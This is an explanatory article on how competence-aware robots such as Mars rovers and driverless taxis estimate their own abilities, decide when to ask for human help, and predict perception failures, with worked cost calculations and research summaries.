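# Competence-aware robots: how rovers and driverless cars judge their own abilities and ask for help

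## What it means for a robot to know its own limits

A competence-aware robot estimates how likely it is to succeed at a given task in a given place and acts on that estimate. It may carry on alone, slow down, take another route, ask a person a question, or stop. Engineers have used versions of this idea in NASA's Mars rovers and in driverless taxis in several American cities. The robot's knowledge of its limits can be as crude as a limit on one electrical reading or as elaborate as a statistical model of its past errors, and it does not involve consciousness.

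One weekend in March 2018, the Curiosity rover stopped a few metres into a drive because the current in the motor of its right middle wheel had passed a warning limit. The team checked the data on the next working day and found no real risk to the vehicle, Fraeman reported in *Sol 2004*, a post on the mission's blog (a sol is a Martian day). A small rock and the rover's angle had made the wheel work a little harder than usual. The team told the rover to back up and try the same drive again.

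In May 2021 a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a lane closed off by traffic cones. According to a company statement printed by Autoblog (2021), the driving software detected an unusual situation and asked for a remote specialist's attention. The specialist's guidance was wrong. BBC News' *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports that the taxi then moved into the open lane, blocked the road entirely, and stayed there for some minutes after workers had removed the cones. When a roadside crew arrived, it drove off, stopped at more cones, and drove off again before a human driver finally took the wheel.

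Both machines stopped and asked people for help. Curiosity missed a weekend's drive because it asked for help it did not need. The taxi needed help but was given bad help.

### Competence and the robot's estimate of it

Competence means how well a robot can do a particular task under particular conditions, so a robot can be competent at one task and not at another in the same place. In December 2024, Curiosity stopped 14 metres into a much longer drive after a wheel caught a low spot between two rocks. According to NASA's *Sols 4398-4401* (2024), the drivers found no major problem and planned to drive on, but they kept the robotic arm folded because the shift of weight from moving it could have made the rover move. In that position, Curiosity was fit to drive and to study rocks from a distance, but not to use its arm.

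The same task can also go from unsafe to safe when a robot moves a very short distance. On a Wednesday in June 2025, the Curiosity team ruled out using the rover's arm because the rocks under its wheels might be unstable. The team spent a sol shifting the rover slightly, and Fraeman (2025) reported in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4584–4585* that by Friday it stood firmly enough for the arm to work.

Perseverance, the newer rover, works out how far it has really moved using visual odometry, software that follows features from one camera image to the next. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this software had a success rate of 99.83% over the mission up to December 2025. Of the failures, 34 (42% of the total) happened on a single 75-metre stretch, out of more than 42 kilometres driven. The ground there was so bland that the software had little to track, though the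 software itself hadn't changed.

Self-assessment is a robot's estimate of its own competence, made before, during or after a task. Curiosity's current limit works during the drive and uses no probability, only an engineer's judgement about which reading is too high. When a robot does produce a probability, one can check its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. About 90% of the tasks it rates 90% likely to succeed should succeed. Good calibration on average doesn't guarantee a good estimate for each task. On Perseverance's figures, a rover that put its chance of success at 99.83% for every run of visual odometry would be well calibrated over the whole mission but badly wrong for those 75 metres, where a warning would have been useful.

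A robot deciding whether to ask for help can go ahead confidently and fail (a missed failure) or ask for help it did not need (a needless request). If it asks more readily, it will have fewer missed failures but more needless requests, and only a better estimate of its own abilities reduces both.

The Curiosity rover routinely asks for help it doesn't need. After a large rock cut short a 28-metre drive in September 2023, a geologist on the team wrote in NASA's *Sols 3957-3959* (2023) that such stops are "nearly always an excess of caution", and credited them with helping to keep the rover safe for 11 years. People look into every stop, so it is easy to check whether most were unnecessary, but much harder to check whether they helped keep the rover safe, since nobody sees what would have happened had it driven on. Some stops are clearly right. On a slope the team had named Bloodstone Hill,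 the onboard software detected very little forward progress and ended the drive early, and NASA's *Sols 2799-2800* concludes that the ground had become too steep and slippery to climb.

### When to ask and when to act

Whether so much caution is a fault depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the robot succeeds alone, F the cost of a failure, and H the cost of asking for help. Suppose that the helper is reliable, so that the task always succeeds once the robot has asked. Going ahead then costs (1 − p)F on average, while asking costs H every time. The robot should ask when

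(1 − p)F > H,

or, rearranged, when p < 1 − H/F. With F = 100 and H = 5, it should ask whenever its chance of success is below 0.95.

The rule uses the true p, but the robot has only an estimate. If a robot estimates its chance of success at 0.97 when the true chance is 0.90, it goes ahead because it calculates an average loss of 3, less than the 5 it would lose by asking. Its actual average loss is 10. The table compares this case with three others that have the same F and H.

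| Robot's estimate | True chance | What the robot does | Average cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 | goes ahead | 3 | 3 |
| 0.97 | 0.90 | goes ahead | 10 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | asks | 5 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | asks | 5 | 5 |

In this example, overconfidence leads to a choice 5 units worse than the better one, and underconfidence to a choice 2 units worse. In the last row, the estimate is off by ten percentage points, but the robot still makes the better choice because 0.80 and 0.90 lie on the same side of the threshold. For this decision, accuracy matters most near 0.95.

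Calibration alone is not enough either, because a robot must also be able to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose half of a robot's tasks have a success chance of 0.99 and half a chance of 0.81. A robot that rates every task at 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, but it asks for help every time, at a cost of 5 per task. An equally well calibrated robot that can tell the two kinds apart goes ahead on the easy tasks, at an average cost of 1, and asks for help on the hard ones, at a cost of 5, for an overall average of 3 per task.

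For a rover, failure is far worse than an unnecessary stop. Suppose losing the vehicle is as bad as losing 10,000 days of work, and a stop loses one day. The rover should then stop whenever the risk of loss exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the risk at a typical stop is 1 in 1,000, engineers will find nothing wrong at about 999 of every 1,000 stops, even though stopping was sensible each time. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the rover judges its own abilities poorly.

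A long run of faults does not prove that a robot judges itself well, because a faulty monitor can produce one too. Perseverance's steering motors had repeated high-current faults on easy ground, with no sign that the wheels were meeting resistance. Maimone and colleagues trace these faults to an earlier change of settings. The team had made the change to prevent a different fault, but it left the motor-control software monitoring the motors for too short a time. Unlike the reading that halted Curiosity in 2018, which came from a wheel that really was working harder, Perseverance's high current did not reflect the terrain. The remedy was another change of settings.

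The 2021 taxi case shows that a helper is not always reliable. If the task succeeds after a request only with probability h, the expected loss from asking is H + (1 − h)F, and the robot should ask when (h − p)F > H. With h = 0.98 and the other numbers as before, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.93. If help does not raise the chance of success, the robot should not ask, however small H is. The rule also assumes that p matches the robot's actual success rate. This is one attraction of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate.

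### Decisions that lead to other decisions

The ask-or-act rule covers one choice between two options. A working robot makes many choices, and each one alters the situation in which it makes the next. The usual tool for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the robot can be in, the actions open to it in each state, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a cost or reward for each step. "Markov" refers to a simplifying assumption: what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and the route by which the robot got there makes no difference. A solution, or policy, assigns an action to every state. The lowest total cost V that the robot can expect from a state s satisfies

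V(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of landing in state s′, and the sum runs over all the states that might follow. In words, the best action is the one with the lowest sum of what it costs now and what the robot should expect to pay later.

Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.90 chance of getting through a cluttered corridor. With the costs above, the average cost is 10 for going ahead and 5 for asking for help. A detour succeeds with probability 0.99 and adds a cost of 3 in time and battery, for an average total of 3 + 1 = 4, so the robot should take the detour without asking. But if the detour drains the battery so much that the robot will certainly need a person's help later, its cost rises to about 9. Asking at the corridor is then the better choice, which a rule based only on the corridor would miss.

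The calculation is only as good as its transition probabilities, which themselves describe the robot's competence. It also assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, an assumption that the bland 75 metres on Mars should put in doubt. Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and their colleagues built their formal model of competence-aware systems on this framework, but they define "competence" differently, as the degree of human involvement that best suits an action in a given state.

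### A day's wait on Mars, seconds in traffic

A Mars rover can usually wait safely, but the wait is long. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and the working day on Earth adds a larger delay. The rover sends its data through orbiting spacecraft, then the team meets and sends up a new plan. Late data make the wait longer. Schwenzer (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852–4858*, describes a Monday in spring 2026 when the team had to plan without knowing exactly where the rover was. It scheduled weather observations and work for AEGIS, software that lets the rover choose its own targets for a laser instrument. Planning returned to normal on Wednesday. That June, Farrand (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4920-4926*, reported that a late Friday transmission kept the team from planning a drive until Monday's session.

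Stopping has side effects even on Mars. When Curiosity halted in December 2024, its antenna was left facing an unexpected direction, which limited direct contact with Earth just before the holiday break. Still, the main drawback of asking for help is lost time, so engineers have a strong reason to let the rover make more decisions itself. Maimone and colleagues report that over 90% of Perseverance's driving was autonomous.

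A driverless car gets its answer far sooner than a rover. In remote assistance, a distant worker gives advice or permission while the car keeps control of its own driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. Waymo says its software can use or reject the advice. It gives the median one-way network delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, but a person still has to look at the scene and think, so a reply takes seconds. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, names an unusual road closure as a case for a specialist's judgement.

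A car may spend those seconds in a live lane, where stopping to ask can itself be dangerous. In March 2026, a Waymo taxi picking up a passenger near the site of a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). For a car, then, H includes a part that grows with every second of waiting and depends on where the car has stopped, and other people may bear most of it.

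The car industry sorts its systems by SAE level, a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the engineering society SAE International. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road throughout. A level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must take over when the car prompts them to. A level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker intends it to drive in. If it cannot go on, it must bring itself to a safe stop. Level 5 would have no such limits on where or when the car can drive. Driverless taxis are level 4. The scale describes who is responsible for what, but doesn't measure how likely a car is to get past a particular row of cones.

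### Where the idea came from

In the late 1990s researchers at NASA and elsewhere began writing about adjustable autonomy, in which control can shift between person and machine during a task. In one early example, Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants that rearranged meetings for them. One assistant asked its owner what to do, received no reply within a time limit, and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. The group moved to Markov decision processes, which let the software weigh the harm of waiting for an answer against the harm of acting on a bad guess.

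In his 2001 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Terrence Fong described collaborative control, in which the robot asks its operator questions, such as whether it can safely drive past an obstacle in a camera image. Fong treated the human as a source of information that might be slow, mistaken or absent, and the robot had to be able to carry on without a reply.

At the same university, from around 2010, Stephanie Rosenthal, Joydeep Biswas and Manuela Veloso developed the CoBots, wheeled robots that escorted visitors and carried things around office buildings. The CoBots had no arms, so they asked passers-by to press lift buttons. When they lost track of their location, they asked people to point it out on a map. They were designed from the start to ask for help, which let fairly limited machines do useful work among people who were not their operators.

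In January 2019 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, took up the question by announcing the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) illustrates the aim with a rider who must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

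The example is useful because it separates the estimated error rate from the amount of experience behind it. If each run counts as one trial, 100 errors in 1,000 runs are consistent with a true error rate of roughly 8 to 12%. One error in 100 runs is consistent with anything from almost zero to about 5%, so the second car seems the better choice despite its shorter record. If it had done only ten runs, all without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as one in four, and the rider would have little evidence to judge it by. Both records also apply only to rain similar to what each car has already driven in.

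The solicitation, which survives in a transcription as DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, split the work into four parts. The learning system would remember the conditions it had met and summarise its behaviour as general strategies, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". From these it would produce competency statements, which would describe its strategy and expected performance in terms a person could understand. The fourth part was a year of demonstrations on military platforms, following three years of research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists contracts totalling $20.9 million with SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems.

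Official pages contain almost nothing about the programme's results. DARPA's *CAML* repeats the aims and states that the programme is complete, but lists no results. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a synopsis on the Pentagon testing office's site, also repeats the aims. The participants give a little more detail. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* announced research on how robots can build competency models of their own perception software. Charles River Analytics, which was not among the four contractors, describes a competency project that assessed obstacle avoidance and route efficiency in a vehicle simulator and was to move to a ground robot next.

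BAE Systems makes the most specific claim about a product. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* quotes the company as saying that the first release of its MindfuL software could detect when a system meets an environment it was not trained for. This covers only part of what DARPA asked for, because a competency statement must also include an estimate of how well the system will perform in that environment.

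## Predicting when cameras and other sensors will mislead the robot

A robot's perception system turns camera images and other sensor readings into estimates that the planner can use, such as the distance to a wall or the robot's position on a map. The planner normally assumes these estimates are correct. When Perseverance's visual odometry kept failing over 75 metres of bland Martian ground, an early warning could only have come from the ground's appearance. Introspective perception provides such warnings by training a second model to predict from the raw sensor data when the main perception system will be wrong.

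### Why a confidence score is a poor guide

Many perception networks produce a number that looks like a confidence. For example, a network that labels each part of an image "clear" or "obstacle" computes a raw score for each label, then uses a formula called softmax to turn the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Raw scores of 4 for "clear" and 1 for "obstacle" become e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95 and 0.05. The 0.95 reflects only the gap between the two raw scores, and it can be read as the probability that the part is clear only if the network is well calibrated.

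*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) points out that most training procedures reward correct labels but do nothing to lower confidence when an error is likely. The resulting classifiers tend to be overconfident. An image unlike anything in the training set also gets two raw scores, which may happen to be far apart.

Other perception systems rely on geometry and have no such score. Engineers can sometimes calculate a theoretical lower limit on these systems' error. But according to *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023), the usual formula assumes that the software has matched the right points from one image to the next, so it underestimates the error when the matching is wrong.

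Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for training a second model to predict a vision program's errors, rather than just training the program better. Many vision programs do not learn at all, and others have so many possible outputs that knowing one is wrong barely helps to identify the right one. In their example of a detector for the colour red, a second model can learn that the detector's answers on black-and-white photographs are worthless, though it cannot work out what colour the object was.

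### Training a second model on the first one's mistakes

Suppose a robot uses a neural network to estimate distance by comparing the views from a stereo camera's two lenses. Engineers record data while the robot drives with this system running. They then find where its distance estimates were wrong and train a second network to predict those errors from the images alone. Both networks then run as the robot drives. When the predicted error is large, the planner can slow down, ignore part of an image, change route or request help.

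Rabiee and Biswas write the main system's output as

estimate = true value + error, with the error drawn from φ(z),

where z is the raw sensor data and φ(z) is a probability distribution. The distribution changes with the input. It might be narrow for a brick wall in daylight and very wide for a puddle. Training adjusts the second model until its predicted distributions are as close as possible to the errors on record.

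Labelling the data is the hard part. People can mark errors by hand, but this is slow, and the labels cover only the places someone has worked through. A robot can also label its own data by comparing the main system's output with that of a better sensor, such as a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor, because the others can use the trained model. The reference can also be a program too slow for driving, since the comparison happens afterwards. A third method is to check earlier estimates against later ones. A robot that estimated a post was 10 metres away can check that figure against a better estimate made from closer up, after allowing for its own movement.

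Automatic labels are only as accurate as the reference sensor used to check the camera. If a glass door causes the same error in both sensors, their readings match, and the training set records a success. The second model then learns to predict that the camera is reliable at glass doors.

### Early tests on photographs and in a forest

The second model that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2014, called ALERT, was deliberately simple. It used 14 kinds of general image feature and a support vector machine, a standard classifier that predates the spread of deep learning. In one task, a vision system had to label grass, asphalt, trees and buildings in pictures from a ground robot. The team used ALERT to rank the test images by how well the vision system was likely to do on them, and let it answer only on the highest-ranked ones. The vision system did clearly better this way than when images were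 dropped at random.

But when the vision system had its own confidence score, that score often did better than ALERT, and the sum of the two did better than either. A confidence score can be consistently much too high and still rank images usefully.

The team also tried a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and a penalty of C points for a wrong answer. On one task, ALERT raised the total score for any C between 0.14 and 9. On another, it helped only when C was between 0.41 and 0.67. The system should always answer when C is below that range and never answer when C is above it. A weak failure predictor is therefore useful only when failing and declining are about equally bad.

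In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) used a second model on a small drone that flew through dense forest at 1.5 metres per second. The main system estimated depth from a single forward camera, and the planner checked 78 possible 5-metre paths for collisions. To create labels for the second model, the team added a stereo camera and measured the fraction of those paths that the single-camera system had judged correctly. This label ignores depth errors that don't affect where the drone can fly. The team kept 10,000 of the 60,000 images for validation, in unbroken sequences so that near-identical neighbouring frames did not end up on both sides of the split.

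When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.5, the drone stopped its normal planning and moved for three seconds without turning, because fast rotation and bad exposure were known causes of error. It averaged more than 1,000 metres between pilot interventions, much farther than an earlier reactive controller. The team designed these emergency movements by hand, and the flights do not show how much of the gain came from them and how much from the timing of the warnings.

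In this experiment the second model did beat the main system's estimate of its own uncertainty. With the least accurate of three depth estimators, the built-in uncertainty estimate was hardly better than chance. Together with the 2014 results, this suggests that a system's own score is most useful when the system is already fairly good and the robot needs the score least.

### Finding the misleading part of an image

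A single score for a whole image does not help a robot steer around a puddle, so Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, trained a network to predict where an obstacle detector would go wrong and how. Their wheeled robot carried a stereo camera and a Kinect, a cheap depth camera that served as the reference. They used each sensor to check whether the ground was free within 10 centimetres of each point on a grid in front of the robot. Comparing the two gives four possible results: a correctly detected obstacle, correctly detected free ground, a false obstacle, which causes a needless stop, or a missed obstacle, which can cause a crash.

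A drive of 1.4 kilometres produced about 6 million automatically labelled image patches. The second network's accuracy, averaged over the four outcomes, was about 90%. It rose above 96% when the researchers excluded the 30% of patches on which the network was least certain. A moving robot would still have to handle those patches, so the higher figure overstates how well it would perform. The Kinect also works badly in strong sunlight, so the training data did not include the brightest outdoor conditions.

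Most of the predicted errors came from reflections, glare or the dark strip at the foot of a wall. When Rabiee and Biswas switched to another stereo program, which could detect a blank wall that the first had missed, and retrained the network, it no longer predicted errors at that wall. A model of errors thus applies to one version of one program, and updating that program calls for at least some retraining.

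The same two researchers then applied the idea to simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while working out where it is on it. A camera-based SLAM program picks out distinctive points, matches them between images and calculates which camera movement best explains the matches. The sharp corner of the robot's own shadow is easy to match, but it moves with the robot, which spoils the calculation.

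Rabiee and Biswas (2020), in *IV-SLAM*, trained a network to give every pixel a cost c between 0 (reliable) and 1 (unreliable). The program then takes fewer points from high-cost areas and limits the influence of each point it does take. The limit is

δ = 7.82 × (1 − c)/(1 + c),

and once the squared mismatch of a point exceeds δ, the penalty for it grows more slowly. The limit is 7.82 at c = 0, about 2.6 at c = 0.5 and zero at c = 1.

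The researchers collected more than 7 kilometres of driving on a university campus and held part of it back for testing. Adding the second model raised the mean distance between tracking failures from 357 to 621 metres. Even over all 7 kilometres, those rates would mean only about 11 failures instead of 20, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On KITTI, a standard set of road recordings with few difficult scenes, the average position error was 0.77% with or without the second model.

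The program did worse than the original on two of the simulated drives. In fast turns, it rejected unreliable points on the road surface and could not find enough others to replace them, so it lost track of its position, while the original kept going with large errors. The training data also lacks examples from the moments when the program estimated its position worst. The labels depend on that estimate, so the researchers had to drop the frames in which a lidar showed it to be poor.

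### From a bad image to a different route

The obstacle and mapping experiments did not extend to route planning. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021), partly funded by DARPA, connected this work to the route planner. The robot has a map of places joined by stretches of route. Each stretch has a travel time and a probability that the robot will get through it without failing. In a new building, this probability starts close to 1.

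Robots seldom crash, so there are few examples for learning to predict crashes, but errors in depth estimates are plentiful and easy to label. The researchers therefore trained one network to find image patches likely to cause depth errors, and two more to predict from those patches whether the robot would fail. One examines all the suspicious patches together, with the rest of the image blacked out, and the other examines them one at a time. The system accepts a warning only if both predict the same type of failure. The whole system ran five times a second on a laptop.

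Each warning changes the robot's belief about the stretch it is on. With p as the probability of failure and l = ln(p/(1 − p)), the update is

new l = l from this observation + old l − starting l.

Suppose the starting probability is 1% and the networks estimate the risk at 30% on the first pass, so the belief rises to 30%. A second estimate of 30% on the next pass raises the belief to 95%, because 30% is strong evidence of risk when the starting probability is 1%, and the formula counts the second estimate as new evidence. If the same shiny panel caused both estimates, the second added little information, and 95% is too high.

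The planner then uses the Markov decision process described earlier to find the route with the shortest expected travel time. Suppose the direct route takes 60 seconds, a failure adds 300, and a detour takes 100. At a 1% risk of failure, the direct route averages 63 seconds, so the robot should take it. At 30%, it averages 150 seconds, so the detour is better. The two routes are equal at a risk of about 13%.

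The researchers compared this planner with one that only counted past failures on each stretch. The failure figures below include both unrecoverable failures, such as crashes, and failures that a person could fix.

| Test | Tasks | Completed, error prediction | Completed, failure counts | Failures avoided, error prediction | Failures avoided, failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze | 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
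| Whole floor of a building | 20 | 20 | 16 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97 | 83 | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

In the simulation, the robot failed 3 times instead of 17. The real-robot tests also showed fewer failures, but they were small. The trials were short and in new places, which favours prediction, because a planner that counts failures has to fail on a stretch before it can avoid it. The gap would probably shrink over months in one building.

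A single network trained to predict failure directly from the camera image did about as well as the full system in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one. This is good evidence that the intermediate step of predicting perception errors helps.

The same principle also works over distances of a few metres. The planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) estimates competence for each region of the image and discards paths that lead through regions where competence is low. If no safe path remains, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away.

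### What the alternatives cost

Counting failures by location takes almost no computation, but the robot must travel each stretch of its route many times, and the counts from one building are useless in another.

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design that engineers train separately, from different random starting points. Their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty. If five networks put a wall at 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 metres, the standard deviation is about 6 centimetres. If they answer 2.5, 3.2, 4.0, 4.8 and 5.5, the average is still 4 metres but the standard deviation is more than a metre. The price is five times the computation and memory. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper imitation, which runs one network many times with a random selection of its units switched off. It avoids training several networks, but 20 runs still take 20 times as long as one. (The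 2019 obstacle work used 20 such runs to measure the second network's own uncertainty, though that network was small.)

A separate error-predicting model adds a fixed amount of computation however large the main network is, and it can be much smaller than the main network because its task is easier. Rabiee and Biswas (2023) compared how well each method predicted the failures of a deep stereo network in simulation. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of failures caught. On scenes like those in training, the ensemble scored 0.72, the separate model 0.69 and dropout 0.63. Without an extra calibration step, the ensemble fell to 0.62 and dropout to 0.49. Since the calibrated ensemble did slightly better than the separate model, the main reasons to use a separate model are that it needs less computation and also works with perception software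 that isn't a neural network.

Evidential networks need only one run to estimate uncertainty. Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir proposed the version for classification in 2018. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each label, and the software adds 1 to each amount. With 18 units for "clear" and none for "obstacle", the totals are 19 and 1, which gives a probability of 19/20 = 0.95 for "clear". The uncertainty is the number of labels divided by the sum of the totals, here 2/20 = 0.1. With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. Strong but evenly balanced evidence also gives a probability of 0.5, but the uncertainty is low. Engineers must change the main network's output and retrain the network. The network also learns how much evidence to output from its training data, and it can output a large amount for an unfamiliar image.

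Newer work on driverless cars monitors the signals inside the driving network. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether such monitors improve predictions that already use the car's state and planned path. This is a sensible test because a car that takes a bend too fast is more likely to fail, so a monitor could seem to predict failure well while detecting little more than speed. Earlier researchers used only the vehicle's state and the number of objects it had detected to predict when human drivers would have to take over.

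### When the scene is new to both models

The second model also learns from past data, so if a robot meets a kind of surface missing from both models' training data, the main system may misjudge it and the second model may fail to predict the error. Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that their method is prone to errors on such inputs. In the route-planning experiments, the networks correctly predicted just over 70% of individual failures in a new simulated environment, and most of their mistakes involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples.

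In an unfamiliar place, the main system may make more errors and the second model may catch a smaller share of them, and these two effects multiply. Suppose the main system is wrong on 2% of familiar images and the second model catches 90% of those errors, so 0.2% of images contain an undetected error. In an unfamiliar place, the main system might be wrong on 20% of images and the second model might catch only 40% of those errors. Then 12% of images would contain an undetected error, 60 times as many.

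However, the forest drone's second model did raise an alarm over open ground, which was not in its training data. This evidence is anecdotal, and training does not guarantee such alarms, but engineers can add separate detectors for unfamiliar scenes.

Rabiee and Biswas mainly respond to this problem by continuing to collect data wherever the robots work, since the labels take so little effort to collect. This should help the second time a robot meets a strange surface, but the first encounter remains a risk. Measuring the second model's uncertainty partly helps, but that measurement comes from a network with the same gaps in its training data.

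Comparing independent sensors during the drive is a better safeguard, because a disagreement between a camera and a lidar shows that something is wrong even if nobody has seen that fault before. But it requires the expensive sensor on every robot, which automatic labelling was meant to avoid. Thick fog can also degrade both sensors at once, and the robot cannot tell from a disagreement alone which sensor is at fault.

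*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) tackles that last problem with calculation instead of extra hardware. The method predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control commands to tell the faults apart. For example, if a car has been steering straight and its camera-based position suddenly jumps two metres sideways, a fault in the camera system explains the jump better than real movement does. This check needs a good model of how the vehicle moves, but no earlier example of the scene that confused the camera.

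A car can also check the decision it makes from what it perceives. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) compares the car's chosen manoeuvre with what the traffic situation calls for. It aims to catch errors caused by brief disturbances, such as a few frames of poor lane estimates as an oncoming vehicle passes. The check was tested on one real failure, four public crash clips and a set of normal driving, which included too few crashes to establish how often it would work. It raised nine false alarms in normal driving, all because the software counted half a conflict whenever the model that interpreted the traffic gave no answer.

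## How a Mars rover judges the ground, its position and its remaining time

Perseverance has driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. *Perseverance Navcam Image Marks Record Drive* (JPL, 2026) reports that a 91-metre drive on 11 October 2026 took Perseverance past the 45.16 kilometres that the Opportunity rover had covered by 2018. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built both rovers and operates Perseverance for NASA. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) puts the new total at 45.22 kilometres.

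People on Earth choose the waypoints, and software called AutoNav finds a way around the obstacles between them. Farkas (2026), in *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*, credits AutoNav with more than 90% of Perseverance's distance, compared with about 5% for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit. The 90% seems to include stretches where AutoNav assessed the ground but did not steer, since a paper on the software, quoted in IFLScience's *Sol 1540*, counts the distance on which AutoNav was used "to evaluate the terrain". In Maimone and colleagues' breakdown of the driving up to December 2025, the rover was free to steer around obstacles for 75% of the distance. For another 23%, it followed a path sent from Earth regardless of what its image processing found.

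A rover driving autonomously must estimate whether it can cross the ground ahead, where it is, and whether it has enough time and energy to continue. Perseverance makes each of these estimates itself and compares them with limits that engineers set in advance.

| Question | What the rover estimates | What engineers set |
|---|---|---|
| Is the path ahead passable? | Height of the ground, and the tilt and clearance along each path | Greatest tilt and smallest clearance allowed |
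| Are the wheels gripping? | Distance really covered, from camera images | Greatest slip allowed |
| Where is the rover? | Its position, and how far off that position might be | Zones to stay inside and zones to avoid |
| Is there time and energy for the next activity? | Battery charge, temperatures and time already used | Permitted start times, cut-offs and energy limits |

Under these checks, the rover can continue as long as every estimate stays within its limit. It does not have to calculate its chance of completing the drive.

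### Height, tilt and clearance

On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, steering itself for 403 of them. This was the longest drive any rover had made in one Martian day. It took 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to Landymore (2025) in *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. The team on Earth had timed the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm enough, and had allowed for the slope of the ground to keep the afternoon Sun from shining into the cameras.

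The rover began each stretch by photographing the ground with a pair of cameras. The closer a rock is, the more its position differs between the left and right images. The software measured this shift for many points, converted each shift into a distance, and built a three-dimensional map of the ground.

The map is much more accurate close to the rover, because distance is inversely proportional to the shift. If a rock 5 metres away shifts by 40 pixels, one 15 metres away shifts by about 13. If the software measures each shift one pixel too small, it places the near rock about 13 centimetres too far away and the distant one about 1.2 metres.

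AutoNav can spot hazards up to 15 metres ahead, but Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) describes it comparing about 1,700 candidate paths that are typically within 6 metres of the rover. The software ranks them by quick measures such as travel time and roughness, then runs a slower collision check, called ACE, on only a handful of the best. Running ACE on every path would take too long on the rover's main processor, which is the same type as Curiosity's.

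ACE checks whether a path would be safe in the worst case. It cannot predict exactly where each wheel will rest, so it draws a box around the likely spot and finds the highest and lowest ground inside. From these heights it calculates the greatest tilt and the smallest clearance that could result. Suppose the rover's belly would be 60 centimetres above level ground and the path crosses a rock 30 centimetres high. The clearance would be 30 centimetres, but only 15 if the wheels settled into hollows 15 centimetres deep. Verma gives the minimum belly clearance as 20 centimetres, so ACE would reject this path even though the rover might well have cleared the rock.

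The engineers also widened the wheel boxes to allow for some slip, because a rover that slides sideways puts its wheels on ground beside its intended track. This makes the check safer, but it rules out some narrow gaps between rocks that the rover could have driven through.

If no path passes the check, the rover stops and waits for instructions. While driving, it also measures its own movement against other limits and ends the drive if it exceeds one. One limit is how far its heading can drift from the planned one, which the team had to relax when the rover drove across slopes in loose ground.

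A fixed tilt limit can severely restrict autonomous driving. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav was limited to slopes of 16 degrees or less. Engineers had based that limit on the worst performance of a test version of Curiosity in pure sand. It allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor during the first three years. Then, for two months in spring 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that the rover could not use AutoNav at all.

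The team responded by reviewing AutoNav's limits. It ran many simulated drives with random variations to make sure that a higher tilt limit would not harm the software's overall performance. Verma now gives the limit as 24 degrees. Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees with autonomous navigation. Adjusting the limit to suit the location made this possible without a better estimate of the terrain.

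### How the rover measures slip

Tilt is only a rough guide to whether a rover can climb, because bedrock and loose sand at the same angle give very different grip. At a site called Midtoya, Perseverance's wheels slipped by more than 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, well below the current tilt limit. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock there and chose other targets.

Slip is the share of commanded wheel travel that does not become forward motion:

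slip = 1 − (actual distance / commanded distance).

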